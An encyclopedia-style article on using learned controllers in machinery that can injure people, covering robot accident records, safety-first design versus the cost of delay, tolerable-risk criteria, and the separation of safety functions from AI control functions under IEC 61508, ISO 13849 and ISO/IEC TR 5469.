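# AI Control of Machinery That Can Injure People

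## Background: dangerous machines and learned controllers

AI control of machinery is the use of trained software to steer or supervise machines that can injure people, such as forklifts, haul trucks, robot arms, process plants and walking robots. It combines machine safety and machine learning, two fields with little shared history. Machine safety is an established engineering discipline with its own terms, standards and accident records, but nearly all of its experience comes from machines that repeat programmed motions. Machine learning produces controllers from examples, and their builders often cannot list in advance what the machine will do.

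### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general design standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines the basic terms. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a moving mass, heat or pressure. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The standard is being revised, and a draft from the German standards body, DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), was open to comment until 14 September 2026.

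Take a driverless warehouse truck, the example truck from here on. It carries pallets between the shelves and a loading dock, in aisles where people also walk and pick goods. Cameras and a laser scanner feed a learned controller, which sends out the steering, drive and brake commands. The truck travels at 2 m/s, rather faster than most people walk. When someone steps into its path, 0.3 s pass before the brakes act, and the brakes then slow it by 2 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers before braking plus the distance it covers while braking:

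2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 m

So if a picker steps out from behind a rack 1 m ahead, the truck hits her even if the controller makes no mistake. The truck travels 0.6 m before the brakes act, and braking over the remaining 0.4 m slows it only to about 1.5 m/s.

The moving truck and the load on its raised forks are both hazards. These hazards are the same at all hours, but the risk is much lower at three in the morning, when the aisles are empty, than at noon. ISO also counts hazards that appear without warning, such as unexpected start-up. A truck standing still with its power on is therefore a hazard too, and the accident records below support including it.

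### Design first, then guard, then warn

Machine builders reduce risk in a fixed order. They first try to remove or reduce the hazard through the machine's design. Then they put guards and protective devices around any hazard that is left. Last, they tell the user about the remaining risk. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, in the copy that Certifico hosts, requires manufacturers to follow the same steps "in the order given".

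A robot arm that lifts hot castings out of a die-casting machine illustrates the three steps. At the design step, the builder might pick a lighter or slower arm, or leave a gap between the arm and the nearest post so that nobody can get pinned there. The builder might also move the grease points and adjustment screws outside the arm's reach, so that people have one less reason to go in. At the guarding step, the builder adds a fence with an interlock that cuts the arm's power when someone opens the gate. At the warning step, the builder adds signs on the gate and a handbook that explains how to lock the power off before entering.

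ISO (2003), a forerunner of the current standard, gives a practical reason for this order: protection built into a machine's design tends to keep working, whereas guards fail or people defeat them, and users do not always follow instructions. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts two early deaths that fit this reasoning. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, climbed over a safety fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power. He then accidentally set the arm moving, and it crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to switch it off. In 1984 an American operator got past the safety rail around a die-casting robot to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. A cell designed to keep scrap off the floor would have removed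 his reason for going in.

### Learned components and where they sit

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An engineer can find the line of code that determines when a conventional truck brakes. A learned controller has no such line, because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers usually change that behaviour by changing the data and training again.

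Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, arrange robot control in levels. At the lowest level, robots follow fixed trajectories. At the next, sensors adjust a few parameters of a programmed motion. Learning comes in above that, first for a single task on a single machine, then as broadly pretrained models that engineers can adapt to many tasks. The highest level, a robot that takes on a new job from an instruction or a demonstration, is still a goal. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that many robots involve no learning and instead run fixed programs or have a human at the controls.

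Where learning does come in, it can occupy four places in a machine.

**Perception** turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. On the example truck, it labels a shape as a person, 3 m ahead and walking left. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for factories in which computer vision maps the floor, locates the robots and marks out zones around people where contact could occur. If perception misses a person, the truck will drive into her even if every later part of the system works perfectly.

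**Planning** picks a route or a sequence of movements. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) cites, as related work, a recent design that combines deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with a conventional trajectory generator that limits jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

In **direct motion control**, the network outputs the motor command itself, with no programmed motion in between. Heydari Shahna's thesis also describes a system of this kind, which combines a trained neural network with a conventional adaptive controller on a heavy wheeled machine. He added two safety layers with different levels of authority over the controllers and had the machine drive circles and S-curves. The system is a research prototype. He writes that strict safety standards have limited the use of AI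 in heavy mobile machinery, and that these machines still depend heavily on human supervision.

**A language model that issues tasks** takes an instruction in words and splits it into jobs for other software to carry out. A supervisor might type that dock 4 has to be clear before the noon lorry arrives, and the model would turn this into a list of pallet moves for the example truck. Kube and colleagues class models that produce such plans and sub-goals separately from those that move the motors. Feng and colleagues note that an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a hazardous motion, and that checking the text does not establish whether the motion respects physical limits.

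The borders between these places are becoming less clear. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output low-level robot commands, so one network handles perception, planning and control. Most of these models are some way from routine factory use. Kube and colleagues assessed 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model did much of the scoring, and experts checked it. Even the best-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria.

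### How conventional robots injure people

The first robot-related death in the United States happened in January 1979, at a Ford plant in Michigan. Robert Williams, who was 25, climbed to the third level of an automated storage system that had developed a fault. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he was investigating the malfunction on 26 January. Posch gives the date as the 25th and says he was fetching parts by hand because the inventory system was having problems. Either way, a one-ton transfer vehicle came up from behind and crushed him. The machine kept working, and no one found his body for half an hour.

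Litton, which had designed and built the system, later alleged that Ford had let Williams go in without a lockout. Lockout means cutting the power and securing the switch so that nobody can restart the machine while someone is inside. A jury awarded Williams's estate $10 million against Litton, which settled for less without admitting negligence. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court refused to let Litton recover the money from Ford.

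Accidents commonly happen when a person is inside a live machine for some non-routine reason. The best evidence is *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research body for workplace safety, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power. Twenty-four of the 41 deaths (59%) involved maintenance. The descriptions gave the type of maintenance in 17 cases, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

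The 59% figure is probably too low. Layne treats it as a lower bound because it depends on the written descriptions mentioning maintenance. The share rose from 42% in 1992–2004 to 73% in 2005–2017, but fuller descriptions in the later years may explain much of that rise. An archived page from the US regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also reports that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment.

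Only seven of the 41 deaths Layne counted involved mobile robots. One death he describes involved a machine much like the example truck. A warehouse worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift when the forklift reactivated and crushed him.

Injuries short of death are far more numerous, and the picture varies with the source:

- Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015–2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of them, mostly with finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mainly broke legs and feet.
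- Suresh and colleagues identified 1,076 compensation claims in Ohio for 2001–2020. About 85% were minor, with at most a week off work. Mobile robots figured in 64 claims. In one, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.
- In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in 2009–2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

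None of these counts is a rate. Yearly claims in Ohio fell by about half over the two decades, but Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injuries per worker because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Any comparison between learned and conventional fleets would need injury rates.

The counts are also unreliable. Claims Journal (2019) reported NIOSH's complaint that robot injuries had no standard classification codes, so researchers rely on keyword searches. These searches miss some cases and include unrelated ones. For example, OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes. In Ohio, more than half of the claims lacked the detail to show whether the robot was in a cage.

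The records contain very little about learned controllers. Most of Layne's cases appear to involve traditional industrial robots. He coded the type of robot, whether it was mobile and whether someone was maintaining it, but nothing about its software, and the descriptions he worked from leave out proprietary information. Suresh and colleagues classified three quarters of the Ohio claims as "collaborative", but that label refers to shared tasks such as welding or material handling, not to whether a robot used AI. They suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. That would help, but two trucks of the same model can run different software, and updates can change a truck's software.

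### When the fence goes

The fence around a conventional cell keeps people out of the arm's reach, so the safety of those outside depends little on the quality of the program. If the arm swings the wrong way, they won't be hurt as long as the fence holds. This is presumably one reason why so many of the people killed had gone inside.

The example truck has no fence. People are within its reach all day, in normal operation, and nobody can lock out the power each time a picker walks down the aisle. The job of the interlocked gate, which is to cut the power when a person comes near, passes to sensors and software. (Whether it should pass to the same software that moves the pallets is a separate question, because a safety function need not share anything with the control function.)

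Programmed motion had the advantage of being predictable. When an arm follows the same path every cycle, an engineer can mark its reach on the floor, along with the spots where it could trap a hand. A learned controller's path depends on what the sensors pick up at that moment, and a crooked pallet or a reflective jacket may produce a route that never came up in testing. People are no easier to predict. Layne mentions the idea of making robot motions predictable to humans, and adds that robots must also be able to predict human movement.

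The three-step order still applies, starting with design. At 1 m/s the example truck needs 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 m to stop, so it stops before reaching the picker who steps out 1 m ahead. But this is guaranteed only if the brakes always act within 0.3 s, and engineers cannot confirm that by reading the code when the brake command comes from a learned controller.

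## The argument for safety-first design

### Two meanings of "safety first"

People use the phrase "safety first" for two different rules. One is that engineers should identify the hazards and set the machine's limits before they tune its performance. The other is that no gain, however large, justifies any added risk.

Giving safety absolute priority would forbid every machine that moves. Even at 0.1 m/s, the example truck needs about 3 cm to stop, which is enough to pin a foot against a rack. Its stopping distance is zero only when it is stationary. Without the truck, people would have to move the goods to the dock by hand, and people get hurt doing that too. A rule against any added risk would therefore forbid both using the truck and doing the work without it.

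Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, accepts in its guide for inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"*, that only stopping an activity removes all of its risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that rules based on an absolute notion of safety could keep automated vehicles off the market completely.

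Setting safety limits before training is a much more modest demand. The engineers first decide how fast the truck may drive where people walk, how close it may pass them and how soon its brakes must act. They then train its controller to move as many pallets per hour as it can within those limits. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* describes a similar procedure for choosing a design. The designer starts with the safest practicable option and moves to the next safest only after showing that the safer one would require an unreasonable sacrifice. For the truck, the options from safest to least safe might be separate aisles for trucks and people, shared aisles that the truck enters only at night, shared aisles at 1 m/s, and shared aisles at 2 m/s. A company that wants the last option would have to show that each of the other three requires an unreasonable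 sacrifice.

### Why limits come before performance

Five premises support this order of work, and each has a weak spot.

Nobody can undo a serious injury. When a controller picks a poor route, the company loses a few minutes and engineers can fix the problem later, but a later fix doesn't help a picker whose foot the truck has crushed. Engineers therefore can't rely on trial and error where the errors injure people. Most injuries heal, and most of the Ohio robot claims were minor, but a truck that bruises one person can kill the next at the same speed, depending on where she is standing. Average losses don't show this variation. Haugen and Rausand note in *Risk acceptance criteria*, their lecture slides on risk assessment, that the "expected" yearly loss in a cost-benefit calculation never actually occurs. A company has either no accident or a very large loss, so it may need to consider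 the worst case as well. This argument is weaker for a small padded arm that cannot do lasting damage.

The person injured also often neither chose the risk nor profits from it. When the truck runs at 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s, the warehouse owner gains and the picker has less time to jump aside. The picker did take the job and earns a wage from it, and the British regulator gives this kind of consent some weight. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk for the wider good of society. A worker's consent therefore raises the limit but does not remove it. And although the picker agreed to the job, probably nobody asked her about the truck's speed. The premise is strongest for visitors and passers-by and weakest for maintenance workers, who know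 the machine and choose to work on it, though they are also prominent among the people robots have killed.

A learned component has no complete specification against which engineers could check it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a reprint of an international technical report, lists this among the basic problems of verifying AI systems. Human forklift drivers have no specification either, and employers let them drive after a course and a test. One difference is that a hundred trucks with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas drivers mostly make separate mistakes. Engineers can also build a limit such as "never exceed 1 m/s within 3 m of a person" into a truck and test it, which they can't do with a driver. Nobody can write down everything good driving involves, but engineers can write down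 limits like this one, which is a good reason to start with them.

The machine can act faster than a person can intervene. At 2 m/s, the truck reaches a picker 1 m ahead in half a second. If a supervisor watching on a screen needs one second to notice her and press the stop button, the truck covers 2 m in that second and another 1.6 m before it stops. This premise is false for some machines, such as a process plant that may drift towards danger over an hour, which leaves an operator time to think. But a machine is often slow because a designer chose to make it slow. If people are supposed to catch the machine's errors, somebody has to decide early on to make it slow enough for them to do so.

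Finally, safeguards added late cost more and are easier to bargain away. HSE considers the design stage to have the greatest scope for reducing risk. *Health and safety by design*, from Britain's Office of Rail and Road (ORR), recommends planning early, partly because this reduces late changes to projects. HSE applies similar reasoning to planning advice near chemical plants, noting that refusing permission for new buildings is cheap compared with making existing ones safe.

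Leaving safeguards until later also makes them negotiable, which may matter more than the added cost. HSE accepts that upgrading old equipment to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable. A safeguard that a builder would have had to include at the start can therefore become optional once the machine exists, because fitting it has become expensive. Commercial pressure can also weaken safety work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations come to see this work as a source of cost and delay, using the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem and argued to regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

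Aisle width and brakes determine how fast the truck can safely go, and a software update cannot change either. A sceptic could fairly object that software is cheap to change and that early safeguards are guesswork, since engineers learn which hazards matter by watching the machine run. Engineers should revise the limits as they learn. The evidence on cost is also rather thin. It consists mostly of regulators' experience, and figures comparing the cost of fitting the same safeguard early and late would be more convincing.

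### When delay kills

The best argument against putting safety work first is that delay also harms people. If a machine would replace something more dangerous, people will keep dying from the existing danger while engineers work out the new machine's limits.

The best-known attempt to count those deaths concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model built at RAND, an American research institute. It estimates yearly road deaths in a future with self-driving cars and in a future without them. The user supplies the assumptions:

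- how much people will drive, and how far self-driving cars will change that
- how much safer conventional cars will become
- when self-driving cars arrive and how widely they spread
- how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, and whether older ones can receive upgrades

If total driving stays the same, the reduction in deaths from self-driving cars depends on both their share of miles and how much safer they are. If they cover a fifth of all miles and are 10% safer, total deaths fall by 0.2 × 10% = 2%. If they cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer, deaths fall by 72%. Most of the benefit comes decades after the launch, so an earlier launch helps mainly by making the larger reductions happen sooner.

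In their main report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare policies. One allows self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The stricter ones wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) spells out two of the scenarios:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
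| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | about 90% better |
| Reach 90% better | 2035 | at launch |
| Reach 80% of all miles | after 40 years | after 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The delay therefore results in about 520,000 more deaths. This compares only two of the 500 scenarios the researchers examined, but Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

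The scenarios cover a wide range of assumptions, but every one for the permissive policy assumes that the cars really are 10% safer on the day they go on sale. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached that point. The early-release scenario also assumes that cars improve faster because more of them are on the road. Kalra and Groves say they use the model to explore assumptions, not to predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

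Kalra placed the right safety standard for release somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry and result in the most deaths of all. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

The same argument applies to a mine. Suppose a company can replace its haul truck drivers and rock face workers with machines, but wants two more years to prove that the machines stop reliably. According to HSE, the yearly risk of death in British mining and quarrying, including offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564 in 1999/2000. At that rate, a two-year delay in a mine with 1,000 workers would lead to at most 0.14 expected deaths, the figure if the machines would have removed all of the risk. In a mine of the same size at the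 regulator's upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, it would lead to up to two expected deaths, so the argument is about fifteen times stronger there.

Taking people out of the mine is also a safety measure, and the best kind. It belongs to the first of the three steps in machine safety because it removes the danger of a truck hitting someone. In a mine with nobody left inside, the delay argument and safety-first design recommend the same thing. Their recommendations differ when some people stay, such as mechanics, surveyors and drivers in mixed traffic, because the new machines can still hit them.

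### What must be known before the argument applies

The delay argument depends on comparing two rates of harm. The first is the rate for the practice that the machine would replace, measured for the same task under the same conditions. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) shows how much this matters for cars. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new self-driving car on quiet city streets in good weather will look excellent compared with the average driver, who drives a 12-year-old car, sometimes in snow. In a mine, the relevant rate is that of the haul-truck drivers, which could be well above or below the industry average.

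The machine's own rate is harder to get, because deaths are rare and a new fleet has little operating history. The American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in 2026 that even for road vehicles, most companies publish little or no mileage. For machines like the example truck, the injury records contain only injury counts.

It also helps to know where the improvement comes from. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical fleet of automated cars that has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary cars, entirely because of automatic emergency braking. The computer driver is slightly more dangerous than a human driver would be in the same car, but the braking system hides this. They call this a "risk subsidy". A warehouse could make the same mistake if its driverless trucks have new scanners and brakes that its old forklifts lack. Its managers should ask what would happen if they fitted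 the same equipment to forklifts with human drivers. That might save most of the lives without any wait.

The machine must also replace the dangerous practice. If a warehouse buys driverless trucks but keeps all its forklifts, it adds traffic to the aisles. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that cheap automated rides would probably lead to more miles, which could raise total deaths even if each mile were moderately safer.

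The strength of the delay argument also depends on the length of the delay. The two RAND scenarios are twenty years apart because one requires near-perfect cars. That is a strong case against requiring perfection before release, and so against giving safety anything close to absolute priority. The case is much weaker against settling a truck's speed limit before tuning its route planner, which might take a few months and might even save time later. I expect the delay argument to outweigh the case for safety-first design where the old practice often kills people, the machine's advantage is large and well measured, and the remaining safety work is slow.

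### Criteria for tolerable risk

With all these numbers, someone still has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Regulators and engineers commonly use four rules for this.

The British rule is that risk must be kept **as low as reasonably practicable**, or ALARP. It goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), which HSE says depended on whether a mine owner could reasonably have made a roof safe. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and must act unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. No formula covers the cases in between, but the greater the risk, the more the owner has to spend relative to the benefit. Haugen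 and Rausand mention a factor of 10 for risks close to the upper limit.

ALARP operates between two boundaries. With rare exceptions, HSE regards a risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it usually asks for no further precautions unless they are reasonably practicable. These figures are guidelines, and the upper limits seldom decide a case because risks in most industries are far below them. HSE is revising its guidance, but it said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

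**At least as good as the existing system** (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or GAMAB) is a French rule for rail and similar transport. A new system's total risk must be no higher than that of an equivalent existing one. Haugen and Rausand note that the word "globally" allows risk to move from some people to others as long as the total does not rise. British inspectors expect more of new facilities, because HSE compares them with the best existing practice.

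**Minimum endogenous mortality** (MEM) is a German rule for limiting individual risk. "Endogenous" deaths are those caused by technology in a broad sense, including work, transport and sport. In developed countries, the rate of these deaths is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, and the rule sets this baseline at 2 in 10,000 per year. A new transport system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000, to anyone's yearly risk of death.

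**Positive risk balance**, the usual rule for self-driving cars, requires them to cause less harm than human drivers, or at least no more. Koopman and Widen trace it to a German ethics commission of 2017. How strict the rule is depends heavily on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Nolte and colleagues note that the UN and EU rules use a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle, a higher bar than an average that includes drunk drivers. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives engineers a way to calculate the balance. For each traffic scenario, they multiply how often it occurs, how likely a crash is and how severe the injuries would be, then add the results into a total that doesn't show who gets hurt.

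### Fewer deaths, but more among bystanders

These rules can give opposite answers about the same machine. Suppose an industry employs 10,000 forklift drivers and 20,000 pickers, and plans to replace all its forklifts with driverless trucks. The drivers would move to work away from the aisles. The figures below are invented:

| | Driver deaths per year | Picker deaths per year | Total | Yearly risk to a picker |
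|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklifts with drivers | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Driverless trucks at 2 m/s | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Driverless trucks at 1 m/s near people | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 |

At 2 m/s, the driverless trucks halve the number of deaths. They pass on positive risk balance and on GAMAB, since both look at the total. But each picker's risk triples. The increase of 2 in 100,000 is twice what MEM allows, so the trucks fail. (MEM was designed for transport systems, and applying it to a warehouse is a stretch, but the conflict between the total and the individual is the same.)

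The pickers' risk is far below the limit for workers but well above 1 in a million, so ALARP requires the owners to look for further precautions. An obvious one is to slow the trucks to 1 m/s near people, which in this example saves 0.4 lives per year. Haugen and Rausand give $1 million to $15 million as the common range for the value of preventing a death. At $10 million, the slower speed is worth $4 million a year. If it costs $6 million a year in late deliveries, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. ALARP probably still requires it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

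Koopman and Widen think the pickers' objection should count even when the total falls. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report, which recommended that no category of road user should end up at greater risk. Koopman proposes separate thresholds, including a positive risk balance and no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, so that a good total cannot make up for a failure elsewhere.

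Applied rigidly, a rule that protects every group would reject a machine that saved 1,000 drivers but killed one additional pedestrian, which is hard to defend to the drivers' families. The rule works better as a reason to go back to the design and look for an option that spares both groups. In the warehouse, the slower truck cuts total deaths from 1.2 to 0.2 a year and leaves no picker worse off than before. But the owners have to consider it early. Once they have promised customers deliveries that depend on a speed of 2 m/s, they would have to explain the $6 million as a loss, and the pickers' safety becomes negotiable.

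## A control function and a safety function are different things

A company that wants its truck to slow to 1 m/s near people can train the learned controller to slow down, or it can fit a separate circuit that cuts the speed whatever the controller commands. Safety engineers generally want the separate circuit, even when the controller is very good, because they distinguish control functions from safety functions.

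A control function makes the machine do its job. On the example truck, the learned controller picks the route, steers, sets the speed and lowers the pallet at the dock. A safety function protects people from one particular event. The usual definition, from the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, is a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event. The technical report reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards repeats this definition. For the truck, one hazardous event is a person in its path, and the safe state is standing still with the brakes on. A certified laser scanner sweeps the area ahead, and when anything enters its field, a brake circuit cuts the drive power and stops the truck without using any information about the pallet or the route.

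The controller can also brake, to line up with a shelf or let a picker pass. Engineers don't count on this braking for safety, because nobody has specified it against a named hazardous event or shown how rarely it fails. Each safety function covers one event, so a truck needs several. For example, the scanner doesn't protect a picker standing under a pallet that slides off the forks.

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), a hazard analysis of a mobile robot, gives good examples of safety requirements. The robot must always stay further from any human than its braking distance. It may drive at no more than 1 m/s within 2 m of a person, and at no more than 0.5 m/s within 1 m. The example truck would need 0.55 m to stop from 1 m/s and about 0.21 m from 0.5 m/s, so both limits leave some margin. None of these requirements depends on what the robot is delivering. In the robot's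 original design, however, a simple proximity check sits inside the navigation controller, alongside the learned perception and the route planner. If they share a computer, one crash could disable both the driving and the protection.

### Reliability is not safety

A machine is reliable if it keeps doing its job without breaking down, and safe if it exposes nobody to an intolerable risk. A reliable machine can still be dangerous. Suppose the example truck has no scanner and its controller was never trained to avoid people. It might deliver every pallet on time for five years and still run over the first picker who steps in front of it.

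A truck with a scanner that trips on dust might halt thirty times a shift. It is unreliable but, at least at first, safe, because each time it fails it stands still with its brakes on. But someone has to walk over and restart it, and many of the deaths Layne counted involved clearing jams or cleaning sensors. Workers may also bypass a scanner that keeps stopping production, so poor reliability can gradually make a safe machine dangerous.

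EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey fulfilment centre, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot worked as designed, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying.

Safety functions have to be reliable, mainly in avoiding dangerous failures, such as the scanner reporting a clear path while a person is standing there. Safety standards limit how often these failures may happen. If the scanner's cable breaks and the brakes come on, the failure is safe.

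### How rarely a safety function may fail

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that act often or continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849, which machine builders use more often, has performance levels (PL) from a to e, and these cover much the same ranges:

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL in IEC 61508 | PL in ISO 13849 |
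|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none | a |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | b and c |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 2 | d |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 | e |
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 4 | none |

Within SIL 1, the boundary between PL b and PL c lies at 3 failures per million hours. Some devices have both a PL and a SIL. A TÜV SÜD certificate for a camera-based guard on press brakes, which bend sheet metal, lists PL e and SIL 3.

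An engineer can use the risk graph in ISO 13849 to choose a performance level (PL) for the truck's person detection. The graph depends on how severe an injury could be, how exposed people are to the hazard, and whether they can usually avoid harm. A loaded truck can kill or maim, and pickers share the aisles with it all day. In an open aisle, a picker can see the truck coming at 2 m/s and step aside, so the graph gives PL d. In a narrow aisle with blind corners, a picker may have nowhere to go, so the graph gives PL e.

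At PL d, a truck that runs 4,000 hours a year may have at most 0.004 dangerous failures of its person detection per year, or one every 250 years. A fleet of 100 such trucks could have one every two and a half years. A failure can injure someone only if a person is in the truck's path before anyone notices the fault.

These rates describe random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks or a chip that burns out. Mistakes in design or software, by contrast, cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 deals with those mistakes mainly through rules on how engineers specify, write and test the software, and the rules get stricter at each higher level.

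A learned detector also makes errors that fit neither category well. It may overlook a person in a reflective jacket even when its hardware is sound and its code is correct. Suppose the truck meets 20 people an hour and the detector overlooks one in 10,000. It would then miss 0.002 people per hour, which is 2,000 times the upper limit for PL d. To stay within the limit, it could overlook at most one person in 20 million. Strictly speaking, the standard's hourly rate doesn't include such misses, but they are just as dangerous to the picker.

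### The standard for driverless trucks

Driverless industrial trucks have their own safety standard, ISO 3691-4. The current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), covers how trucks detect people in their path and how that detection is tested. It also covers brakes, emergency stops, overspeed detection, prevention of automatic restart, and preparation of the zones where the trucks operate. None of its clause headings concerns learned software.

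The standard also grades the truck's safety functions. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a German testing company, explains that a table in the previous edition gives each one a performance level (PL) based on the hazards involved. According to *ISO 3691-4 Deep Dive*, an unofficial summary by kvynlim, the table has 27 safety functions and gives PL d for the service brake, though the summary's clause numbers don't match the official contents list. The laser scanners that builders usually fit to detect people are also rated PL d, which agrees with the risk graph for an open aisle.

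TÜV Rheinland adds that the truck's control system must safely control its speed, stability, load and steering. Classing all steering as a control function and all stopping as a safety function is therefore too simple. If the learned controller takes a corner too fast with the forks raised, the truck can tip over even if no one has entered the scanner's field. The builder can prevent this without certifying the whole controller by adding a separate circuit that monitors the speed and steering angle and slows the truck before it tips.

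### Sorting AI by its role and by how well engineers can check it

The separation between control and safety functions works well as long as the AI performs only control functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprinted, classifies AI systems used for either function by usage level and technology class. Usage level describes the AI's role, and technology class describes how far engineers can show that it has the properties a safety system needs.

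- In class I, engineers can develop and review the technology with existing safety standards.
- In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that fill the gap.
- In class III, existing standards don't work and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

One component can contain parts from different classes. The C++ libraries underneath a neural network may be class I, while the deep learning model built on them is more likely class II or III. The two scales combine as follows:

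| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions (for example, diagnostics) | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
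| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automatic decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No adequate methods known |
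| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, training must be finished before the system goes into use. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning while the machine runs. The class III column records what experts knew in 2024, so a component can move to class II once someone finds suitable methods. The report offers the scheme as an example classification, not a binding rule.

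A camera system belongs at A1 if it uses a neural network to recognise people and stops the machine when it finds one. Its builder has to show that the network is class II, because the table has no route for class III.

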